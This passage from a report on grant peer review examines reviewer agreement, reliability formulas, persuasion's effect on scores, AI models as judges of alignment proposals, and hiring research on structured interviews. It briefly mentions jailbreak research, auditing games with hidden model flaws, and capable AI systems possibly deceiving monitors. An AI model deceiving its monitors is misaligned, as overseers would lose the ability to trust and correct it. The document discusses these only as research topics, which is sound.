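Reviewing has probably not become much more erratic since. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) uses public reviews of 36,113 papers at ICLR, another machine learning conference, and estimates that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025. An apparent rise over those years mostly disappeared when Huang included withdrawn papers. Unlike reviewers of grant proposals, all these conference reviewers could check finished results.

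### Why strong proposals produce the most disagreement

The zero from Wisconsin sounds as if reviewers were guessing, but the choice of applications explains much of it. NIH had eventually funded all 25, some of them only after revision, so the set contained few really weak ones. The reliability of one reviewer's score is

ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance of the quality that reviewers perceive in common, and σ² is the variance of their individual disagreements. Suppose σ² is 2. If the proposals range from hopeless to excellent and τ² is 1, reliability is 0.33. If all the proposals are strong and τ² is only 0.1, reliability falls to 0.05, although the reviewers are just as careful as before.

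In a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, one reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34, and the average of three had 0.61. Among roughly the best-scoring two-thirds of the same applications, the estimated reliability of one reviewer's score fell to zero. This result somewhat exaggerates the drop, because selecting applications by their average score also removes some of the real differences between them. Still, a low figure for strong applications doesn't mean that peer review as a whole is arbitrary. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* similarly reports that pairs of reviewers agreed about whether an application was fundable 81–82% of the time for weaker applications and 33–35% of the time for the top-scoring ones.

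This is a good defence of reviewers, but it gives funders little reassurance. A funder with money for one proposal in ten has to choose among the strong ones, and reviewers agree least about those.

Some of the disagreement comes from reviewers' knowledge. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Specialists' scores differed from one another by about 15% more than those of general panel members, contrary to the researchers' expectation, perhaps because specialists could see problems that informed people disagree about. Specialists may also be harsher. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* reports an experiment in which 150 medical proposals were randomly assigned among 142 evaluators, who gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Alignment researchers dispute which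 approaches can work at all, so an average score may hide a substantive disagreement that the funder should know about.

### Do better scores lead to better research?

Reviewers, whether human or AI, can agree and still choose badly. *APRES* (2026) found that AI committees agreed with each other more than human committees do, especially when the models came from the same family. But models with similar training may also make the same mistakes.

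Cortes and Lawrence compared the NeurIPS scores with citations seven years later. Among 414 papers accepted in 2014, the correlation between score and citations was 0.05, which could be due to chance. Among the rejected papers they could trace, those with higher scores collected more citations. They concluded that reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones.

The most favourable evidence on grant peer review is Li and Agha (2015), reproduced in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* They followed 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A grant's percentile score ranks it among the applications that the same committee considered that year, with 0 as the best. Scores one standard deviation worse, about 10 points, were associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents.

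Those figures come from comparing applicants with similar publications, earlier grants, experience and institutions. The drop in citations is 20% when grants are compared only within the same committee and year, without adjusting for the applicant's background. So background accounts for about a quarter of the link, and reviewers seem to have noticed something in the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV.

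*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data and reached a much gloomier conclusion. It kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these, the score explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. Given one more productive grant and one less productive one, the more productive grant would have the better score 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the projects with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

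Both results can be true because a real average difference can be tiny compared with the differences between individual projects. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, so a 15% drop is about 43, but the standard deviation was 574. Dividing 43 by 574 and squaring the result gives 0.6%. This is roughly the share of variation that the difference explains, and it is close to what Fang and colleagues found. An agency that makes thousands of grants gains a lot from a 15% difference, but a funder choosing between two strong proposals learns almost nothing from a gap of a few points in their review scores.

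Review scores are more informative among the very best proposals. Li and Agha found the steepest relationship between scores and outcomes there, and Fang and colleagues found that grants with a score of 2 or better received clearly more citations than the rest. Grants scoring between 3 and 20 hardly differed. This suggests funding the rare proposal that nearly every reviewer admires and treating small differences among the others as ties, which some funders break by drawing lots.

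Citations are a poor enough measure of research to make both studies' results uncertain. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while NIH became more selective, so later grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same year, but Fang and colleagues could not. NIH often funded applications with worse scores late in the year and on reduced budgets, which may have limited their output. Both studies cover only funded grants, so they can't show whether NIH rejected better applications.

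Persuasive writing, including promotional wording, can also attract citations, so scores may predict citations even when reviewers have misjudged the research. Li and Agha adjusted for earlier NIH grants as a rough measure of skill at writing proposals, and the link between scores and citations barely changed. But two people with the same number of grants can differ widely in that skill. In alignment, citations may be the wrong measure altogether, because a technique can become popular for making models more useful without making them safer.

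### How many reviewers are enough?

If reviewers judge independently, the *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the reliability of their average:

*R*ₙ = *n*ρ / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the reliability of one score and *n* is the number of reviewers. In the Wisconsin panels, ρ was 0.084 before discussion, so averages of three scores should have had a reliability of about 0.22. Pier and colleagues found 0.23. The table shows the formula's results for three values of ρ.

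| Reviewers | ρ = 0.08 (Forscher and colleagues) | ρ = 0.23 (Research Council of Norway) | ρ = 0.34 (NIH, all applications) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The first few extra reviewers help most. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that the four Norwegian funders, which averaged 3.5 to 4.7 reviewers per application, would need 8 to 14 to reach a reliability of 0.75, a level commonly considered good. Correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement arose because particular reviewers reacted differently to particular applications.

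Reliability also varies enough between programmes that a funder should measure its own. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU’s Seventh Framework Programme* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) found that reviewers of European research grants, usually three per proposal, agreed closely even before they met.

Extra reviews take a lot of reviewer time. Ten half-hour reviews for each of the Alignment Project's 800 or so short forms would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. It would take less time to give every form two or three independent reviews and add more only for those near the cutoff.

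The formula overestimates reliability when reviewers aren't independent. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half the variation in the 2014 NeurIPS scores came from a quality on which reviewers agreed. With ρ = 0.5, the formula gives a correlation of 0.75 between the averages of two sets of three reviewers, but the actual correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, so some of their agreement came from an opinion that had spread within the group rather than a shared perception of quality.

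### Why averaging leaves persuasion in place

A simple model separates the luck that more reviewers can remove from the bias that they can't. Let a reviewer's score be

*S* = *M* + *P* + *E*

where *M* is the project's research merit, *P* is the applicant's persuasiveness and *E* is noise, the part peculiar to that reviewer. Assume that all three are independent and bell-shaped with variance 1. Every reviewer of a proposal responds to the same *M* and *P*, but each has a different *E*. Averaging *n* reviewers reduces the variance of the noise to 1/*n* and leaves the other two terms alone, so the average score has variance 2 + 1/*n*.

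Suppose the funder supports the top 10%. The top tenth of any bell curve lies on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Merit makes up only part of a high score, so the average merit of the funded projects is

1.755 / √(2 + 1/*n*)

standard deviations above that of all applicants. If persuasiveness had no effect, the 2 would become a 1. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation with a noise variance of 6.7 instead of 1, which makes one reviewer's reliability 0.23 when persuasiveness counts, as at the Research Council of Norway.

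| Reviewers | Low noise | Low noise, no persuasion | High noise | High noise, no persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.24 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.52 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.67 | 1.07 | 1.36 |
| Unlimited | 1.24 | 1.75 | 1.24 | 1.75 |

With low noise, a single reviewer who is immune to persuasion chooses as well as an unlimited number who aren't. Adding reviewers also makes the funder select more strongly for persuasiveness, because merit (*M*) and persuasiveness (*P*) contribute identically to the score. The funded applicants' average persuasiveness rises from 1.01 to 1.24, just as their average merit does. The reliability of the average score rises from 0.67 towards 1, so a funder who checked only whether reviewers agreed would think the process was nearly perfect, but the score's correlation with merit never exceeds 0.71.

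In the high-noise columns, adding reviewers raises merit more than removing persuasion does. For a funder with one reviewer per proposal, removing persuasion raises average merit only from 0.60 to 0.63, while adding two reviewers raises it to 0.85. For a funder with three, going to ten also helps more than removing persuasion. So a funder whose reviewers disagree as much as Norway's should probably get a few more independent scores before spending heavily on resisting persuasion, which becomes the larger problem once the noise is low.

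A meeting can undo the benefit of extra reviewers. If ten reviewers all adopt the score of whoever speaks most forcefully, they appear to agree, but the funder has only one reviewer's judgment.

The model's variance of 1 for persuasiveness is invented, and it may be too high for written proposals because promotional words are only modestly linked to funding. Persuasiveness and merit are also probably correlated, since people who understand a problem can often explain it better. With a correlation of 0.3, unlimited reviewers would achieve 1.41 instead of 1.24, still well short of 1.75.

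Averaging reviewers' scores fails to correct for persuasion only when the pitch sways all of them. If a grand vision impresses one reviewer and irritates another, their reactions partly cancel out. A funder therefore gains more from a fourth reviewer with different training and tastes than from one in the same circle as the first three, even if the panel's scores then look less consistent.

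## Can anyone tell good alignment proposals from bad ones in advance?

Adding reviewers helps only if each of them can recognise some research merit in a proposal. It is hard to test whether alignment researchers can, because there is no agreed list of good and bad projects. Some studies instead check whether experts agree about proposals, while others test whether the ideas experts preferred did best when carried out. Both kinds of study suggest that experts can spot some very clear differences but are poor at telling apart proposals that all look reasonable.

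### How far alignment researchers agree

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark to test whether AI models can judge safety proposals as experienced researchers do. They first had to find out how often the researchers agree with each other, which may be the more useful result for a funder.

The team started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the safety organisation Redwood Research had written for Anthropic's four-month fellowship. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. For each of 45 questions, the model wrote three new proposals of about 280 words. Because the same model wrote all 135, no author's name or track record could sway the judges.

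Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them worked on each question. They had about six minutes to score each proposal alone, then about four more to discuss disagreements with a partner and revise their scores. They also reported how confident they were.

The table shows how often researchers' preferences between two proposals matched those of the other discussion pair. Chance would give 50%.

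| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not raise agreement with outsiders, and it did not raise agreement between committees at NeurIPS either. Agreement rose only among researchers who were strongly confident, where it reached 68%. Baig and colleagues think the conversation added information in those cases, because averaging the two partners' first scores gave 57%. They may be right, but with only 65 comparisons, the rise could also be luck.

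For the benchmark, they kept only pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other after discussion, and they let no proposal appear more than ten times. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, with the researcher's preference as the correct answer, or label. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time, or 83% when counting only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

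Experts can agree reasonably well when one of them sees a large difference between two proposals and is sure of it. But a funder deciding between applications near the cutoff mostly faces the kind of pairs that the benchmark left out. The proposals the experts compared may also have been unusually similar in quality, since they came from one system that had already discarded its weaker drafts. Reviewers in any field agree less about proposals of similar quality.

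### What agreement reveals about accuracy

Suppose that one of two proposals really is better, and that each judge independently picks it with probability *a*. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Agreement of 77% then implies that each judge is right about 87% of the time. Agreement of 53%, the rate for all preferences before discussion, implies about 62%. Judges who hardly seem to agree may therefore still know something useful, and averaging several judges' opinions would reveal it.

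But the calculation fails if judges share a mistake, such as overrating a fashionable technique. The researchers in *TASTE* came only from the MATS fellowship and the Constellation research centre, and Baig and colleagues acknowledge that other safety researchers may have different views. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the labels record these researchers' preferences, and no one knows which projects would have produced better research.

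### AI systems as judges

Baig and colleagues tested 19 AI models on the 92 pairs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the experts' labels 60% of the time. The other models did no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general agentic work. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5 only narrowly beat chance. Its score rose with more time to reason, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

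The models focused on how well a proposal answered its question, although their instructions told them not to. Fable 5 matched the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score of 60% implies that it matched only about a quarter of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. A funder's call for proposals plays the same role as these questions, so an AI judge may favour applicants who repeat the call back to the funder.

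Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' judgments of importance correlated strongly with their own choices (0.56 to 0.83) but weakly with the experts' choices (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty correlated better with the experts' choices (0.36 to 0.51), but the models gave novelty almost no weight when choosing. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a similar finding that AI-written paper reviews focus on technical validity and neglect novelty. If an applicant can make a project seem important just by saying it is, an AI judge could be easier to fool than a person. *TASTE* did not test this, but a funder easily could by adding grand claims to old applications and checking whether the scores rise.

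AI judges can also be too generous. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, caught only 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered unsound, and it passed every sound one. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but also wrongly failed about 26% of the sound ones. Random rejection would have failed both kinds equally often, so the model had some ability to judge soundness that didn't show with the ordinary prompt. Current models may behave differently, so a funder would have to test its own model and prompt on proposals the funder has already judged.

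For now, AI seems more useful for preparing human judges than for replacing them. Of 129 disagreements between the researchers in *TASTE*, 17% arose mainly because someone had misread the proposal and 9% because someone did not know of earlier work. An AI system could catch many of these errors before anyone scores the proposal.

### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

Carrying out ideas tests the experts' judgment far more directly than comparing opinions does. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto took the first step toward such a test in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), which involved more than 100 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Some wrote research ideas, and others scored them alongside an AI system's ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as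 more novel. Better prose is an unlikely explanation, because an AI model had first rewritten all the ideas in the same style.

The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying them out. People wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. The researchers could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method. Each handed in code and a short paper, and 58 reviewers then scored the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

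| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be 1.2 points more effective than the human ones. Afterwards, reviewers rated the AI ideas 0.7 points less effective. The AI ideas' scores clearly fell on every criterion, but the human ideas' final lead could be chance. It is statistically significant only if each of the 181 reviews counts as independent evidence, and several reviews of the same project aren't independent.

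The researchers who worked on AI ideas put in fewer hours (94 on average, compared with 113), which might have hurt the results. But reviewers thought both groups had followed the original ideas equally faithfully and written code of similar quality. A more serious limitation for funders is that the researchers couldn't change the core method. A grantee who finds that a method doesn't work will usually try another, so the study tested plans more strictly than a grant would.

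Reviewers accurately predicted how exciting and effective the human ideas would be on average, but they were much worse at predicting which ones would do well. Si and colleagues found that scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting than the others afterward. With about 20 ideas in each group, these correlations could be off by 0.4 or more. Disagreement among reviewers also weakens the correlations. If the average scores before and after each had a reliability of 0.5, even perfect foresight would produce a correlation of only about √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. The study shows that a whole class of proposals can look better than it is, but it doesn't establish how well reviewers can judge individual proposals.

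### Predicting which idea will work

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) is a larger study of a narrower question. Jiaxin Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of competing ideas from AI papers, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model (getting round its safeguards), along with the results of the experiments that compared them. They asked experts and AI systems to predict which idea in each pair had performed better.

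The human experts were right on 48.9% of the NLP pairs, which is about chance. Wen and colleagues trained an AI system on about 6,000 earlier pairs, and it scored 64.4% on the same NLP pairs. It scored 77% on the full test set of 1,585 pairs from all fields and 63.6% on unpublished ideas, which it could not have learned about from the literature. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, did no better than chance without this training.

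This reflects badly on expert intuition, though perhaps not as badly as it seems. Researchers rarely publish comparisons with hopeless methods, so these pairs leave out most of the easy decisions a funder makes. The more useful finding is that the trained system had learned from outcomes, a kind of feedback that experts who review proposals seldom get. Training an AI judge on a funder's past decisions would teach it to copy the reviewers' preferences, including their taste for a good pitch.

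AI has become much better at research since Si and colleagues ran their study with a 2024 model. According to analyses cited by Hall and Myers (2026) in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, AI's ability to direct its own research now exceeds a human expert baseline. In their own test, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. This matters to funders because a well-designed experiment on an unimportant question can make a very convincing proposal.

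*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals, written by six current AI models using only the literature up to 2025, with papers that people published in 2026. In blind reviews by experts, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. People tend to publish the projects that worked, which may explain part of the gap in expected success. Expected success is also a forecast by experts, the kind of judgment that Wen and colleagues found to be no better than chance.

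AI-written alignment proposals can already pass as human ones. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues generated 40, picked the best two and entered them in the first round of selection for Anthropic's fellowship without telling the judges. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them. Two proposals are too few to prove much, but ranking in the middle of a group of proposals by professional safety researchers is respectable for a model that is now a year old. Baig and colleagues attribute this result partly to good ideas and partly to how little a reviewer can check in half an hour or less.

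### Why alignment is especially hard to judge

In *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues had an AI model sort the 129 disagreements in the researchers' recorded discussions by their main cause. The most common cause, at 23%, was differing expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would still work in new situations or how future AI systems would behave. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. In one case, a researcher favoured a simple first check on whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces in a model, but their partner thought this lacked novelty. They explained their reasons to each other and kept their rankings almost unchanged.

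Disagreements like these often come from rival views of the whole problem, so reading the proposals more carefully won't settle them. One example is a proposal to train one AI to monitor another. A reviewer who expects the main danger to come from systems only a little more capable than today's may think it excellent, while one who expects much more capable systems to deceive any monitor may think it nearly worthless. The two could still agree completely on how well the monitor would perform in the experiments. Averaging their scores would give the proposal a middling rating that neither reviewer thinks it deserves.

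Alignment researchers have many measures of success but little agreement on what they show, whereas in many sciences a shared measure would eventually show who had been right. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant shortcomings, both technical and in how well the tests relate to real-world harm. A project can therefore raise its benchmark score as promised while people still disagree about whether it made anything safer.

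Some projects have a result that anyone can check. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls these "number-go-up tasks". Examples include auditing games, in which researchers look for a flaw that someone has hidden in a model, and making models more robust to jailbreaks. It is much harder to create such a task for whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. People must also decide which numbers are worth raising.

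A funder can judge projects that will soon produce measurable results differently from those that won't. For a jailbreak defence, it can ask each reviewer to predict the result before the work starts, perhaps as a 60% chance that the defence halves the rate of successful attacks. After a few dozen grants, the funder will know which reviewers predict well. For a theory of how deception might arise in future models, no result will arrive in time to score their predictions, so the funder can instead ask reviewers which assumptions about future AI the project depends on, then decide how much to bet on those assumptions. If it treats both kinds of project alike, it will probably come to favour the measurable ones, because their applicants can make firm promises and reviewers can feel sure about them.

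### Looking back at finished grants

Funders could also learn from how their past grants turned out, but few reviews of alignment grants have been published. The best known is *2018–2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees: How did they do?* (2021), in which Nuño Sempere, an independent researcher, used mostly public information to judge how 23 grants had gone.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
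| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as good as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 17 grants with a known outcome, 11 (about 65%) met or beat expectations. The rate for all 23 could be anywhere from 48% to 74%, depending on how the other six turned out. Sempere could find very little about those six, which received more than a third of the money. They may have failed, or they may have funded work that leaves no public trace, such as a year of study.

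A success rate of around 65% would be respectable for mostly small, speculative grants, but it doesn't measure the fund's foresight. One person judged the outcomes against their own expectations and left out some grantees because of conflicts of interest. The fund also supported projects outside alignment. Above all, the reviewer did not examine rejected applicants, many of whom might have done just as well with the money, or compare the outcomes with how confident the fund's managers had been in each grant. If the grants they were surest of had done no better than the ones they hesitated over, their confidence would have had little predictive value, however many of the 23 succeeded.

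## Do written criteria and structured scoring reduce the pull of a good pitch?

Even if evaluators can't predict which alignment projects will succeed, a funder can require them to judge every application on the same criteria. Funders usually do this with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with a scale for scoring each one. An evaluator who simply likes an applicant then has to give a high score for something specific, such as the design of an experiment, and colleagues can check whether the proposal supports that score. Hiring research suggests that this structure improves decisions, but less so when the criteria themselves reward good presentation.

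### The complaint that funders judge informally

In June 2025, the former head of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, published a critique of how AI safety funders choose grants. He argued that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF rely on intuition, don't score applications against written criteria and rarely explain their refusals. He also concluded from staff profiles that nobody on their AI safety teams had ever made grants for a foundation outside effective altruism. Longview employed someone who had run nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation for a decade, but not on its AI team.

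He was not a neutral observer, since these funders had refused CAIP money and it had closed for lack of funds. Funders using a rubric might have rejected CAIP too. His case also concerns policy work more than technical research, because he mainly wanted funders to spend less on research and more on political advocacy.

He published some of the letters he received. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skills, without saying how it had judged them. Longview wrote that CAIP was doing good work but that other groups were more promising. Open Philanthropy had published six criteria for such grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness, and had warned that it would weigh them holistically. The critic could match at most three of them to anything in its letter. But a short, polite letter is poor evidence of how a funder reached its decision, and the staff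 may have discussed all six.

His model was the grant competitions for homelessness services that he had helped run in about 30 counties in the western United States. Applicants could earn up to 3 points for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 8 for providing as many apartments as they had promised. Where nobody could count the results, independent judges scored applications against detailed descriptions, and the organisers averaged and published the scores. He thinks a grantmaker who disagrees with the total score should be able to overrule it, but should have to explain why in writing.

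Alignment funders could copy the detailed descriptions but not the points for apartments, because an alignment proposal consists mostly of promises, and a count of papers is weak evidence of research merit. Some funders outside his five already publish criteria. AISI did so for the Alignment Project, and Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) states that the institute favours capable teams, risky ideas with a large possible payoff, and concrete milestones within one to three years.

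### How the funders answered

One grantmaker told the critic that applicants would game explicit targets. For example, the grantmaker said, if a funder counted meetings with congressional staff, advocacy groups would arrange hundreds of pointless ones. The critic replied that the funder could score the quality of the meetings too. He compared rubrics to food safety inspections, where restaurants know the checklist in advance but the easiest way to pass is to keep the kitchen clean.

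That comparison suits finished work, which an inspector can visit, but it fits proposals poorly because an applicant can often meet a criterion just by writing the right sentence. If a published rubric gives points for discussing how the project could fail, every application will soon include a paragraph on failure, many of them written by AI. Publishing the criteria still spares unsuitable applicants the work of applying, but the points should go to things that are hard to fake, such as working code or a pilot result.

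Another reply was that nobody can estimate cost-effectiveness in this field. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had suggested counting "micro-dooms", where a project that cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.01% would score 100 micro-dooms. He later decided that such estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly have to make qualitative guesses. The critic answered that a rough number is better than none, and that grantmakers who can't guess even the order of magnitude shouldn't be choosing between individual projects.

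The last step doesn't follow, because a reviewer can see that one experiment has a fatal flaw and another doesn't without knowing how far the good one would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Numerical estimates of risk reduction can also make a pitch more persuasive, since an applicant who confidently estimates 100 micro-dooms looks more rigorous than one who admits not knowing.

Another manager at the fund doubted that any functioning fund has formal criteria, and said the fund had deliberately chosen managers with different principles. The critic pointed to foundations that do use formal criteria, and suggested that each manager could publish their own. Variety among evaluators is useful, but they can still all answer the same questions. The funder can then see whether they disagree about the importance of the problem or the quality of the method.

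Much of the discussion in the LessWrong comments was about staffing. One grantmaker wrote that few qualified people want to make grants full-time, and that part-timers take as long to vet as full-timers but do much less work. The critic suggested hiring experienced staff from ordinary foundations to check budgets and targets, and having part-time advisers judge the research.

Coefficient Giving makes a case for its own experience in its May 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, saying it has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and learned from watching their effects. It also expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and a staff member adds in the comments that the generalist jobs often suit recent graduates. Those recruits would benefit most from written standards, because they haven't watched a decade of grants succeed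 or fail.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's single score

Of the five funders, the Long-Term Future Fund came closest to a public scoring rule. One manager, the principal investigator, assessed each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. The threshold had usually been between 2.0 and 2.5, but was 2.9 in the description the critic quoted. He objected that the rule only turned an overall impression into a number, and that the score would not show whether managers were biased towards research or towards eloquent applicants.

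The LTFF closed in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says that up to three-quarters of its remaining money will go out mainly through Lightcone Commons, where evaluators rank projects instead. It also says the old name did not go to a new team because the fund's record mostly reflects the judgment of particular people. The announcement of its successor, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, promises quarterly reports on what the new fund supports and why, but contains no scoring rule.

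The old rule is still in use at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some of the managers planned to continue part-time. The fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes the same scale, with a threshold between 2.5 and 3. It also lists the factors its grantmakers care about, including track record and the risk of doing harm, but they give only one overall score.

At this fund, the other managers read the lead's assessment before they score. Suppose a project needs an average score of 2.5 to pass (all numbers here are invented). After a good call with the applicant, the lead gives it +4, while two colleagues working alone would have given it +1 and +2. The average would then be 2.3, and the project would fail. If reading the lead's write-up moves each colleague a third of the way towards +4, their scores become +2 and +2.7, the average rises to 2.9, and the project passes. The colleagues may have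 learned something from the write-up, but the applicant's charm may also have influenced them through the lead.

### What hiring research shows

Grantmakers spend much of their time judging people, and success in the job depends heavily on doing this well, according to 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Psychologists have studied the same task in hiring for decades. In a *structured interview*, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers on a fixed scale. In an *unstructured interview*, the interviewer chooses what to ask during the conversation. Most calls between funders and applicants are presumably unstructured.

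*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the average correlation between each selection method and later job performance, where 0 means the method is useless and 1 means it predicts perfectly. The table compares these estimates with those in a standard 1998 review. The last column gives a pessimistic value that the correlation should exceed in about nine out of ten settings.

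| Method | 1998 estimate | Newer estimate | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Sample of the work | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

If an employer hires the top tenth of candidates by interview score, and scores and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.42 means the average recruit performs 0.74 standard deviations better than the average candidate. With a correlation of 0.19, the gain is 0.33. A criterion that is easy to count can still be a poor choice for a rubric, since years of experience (the last row) predicted almost nothing.

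Researchers dispute how much structure helps. *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994), an earlier analysis covering 86,311 people, also found that structure mattered. Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012) reworked the same data with new statistical corrections and questioned the usual conclusion. One of these corrections accounts for current employees differing less from each other than applicants do, which makes a selection method look less accurate than it is. Sackett and colleagues argue that researchers had generally overcorrected for this, because about 80% of studies tested current employees, for whom the problem is usually small.

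These averages also don't show why structure helps. Structured interviews tend to ask about the job, so the questions may matter more than the scoring. And when studies measure performance by supervisors' ratings, likeable employees may do well on those too.

Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, tested whether a conversation can make judgment worse. They asked 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University to predict other students' grades for a semester. Each participant interviewed one student for 20 minutes, and most also predicted the grades of another student they never met. Before predicting, the participants saw each student's past grades and learned that these were the best single predictor.

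The students' predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.31 after an interview and 0.61 without one. Past grades alone would have achieved 0.65. Evidently, they let the conversation distract them from better information they already had.

Halfway through some of the interviews, the interviewee secretly began answering yes or no by a rule based on the letters in the question. None of these conversations broke down. The interviewers rated the information they got as highly as other interviewers did, at 3.3 out of 4 compared with 3.0 and 3.1 for the two kinds of honest interview. When Dana and colleagues described the experiment to 169 other students, 57% thought even a random interview would produce better predictions than no interview.

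The evidence that interviews make predictions less accurate is weaker than the evidence that people trust them too much. In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them, and they predicted about equally well with an interview (0.28) and without one (0.26). Past grades were a weaker guide for this group of interviewees, at 0.37, so there was less useful information for the interviews to distract from. An alignment funder's position may be closer to this one, since a newcomer to the field has no record as informative as a student's past grades.

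Dana and colleagues also describe a natural experiment from 1979, when a new law required the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more applicants, whom it had first rejected largely because of unstructured interviews. By the end of their first year after graduation, these students had done as well as the others in their studies and with patients.

Dana and colleagues recommend against using unstructured interviews for selection decisions. For alignment funders, a structured call seems better than no call, because applicants can explain their methods in more detail than a 500-word form allows. Questions about the research also resemble a job knowledge test, and such tests predict performance almost as well as structured interviews do. The funder should ask every applicant the same core questions and have evaluators write down a score for each answer before they talk to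 each other.

### Scoring the parts before the whole

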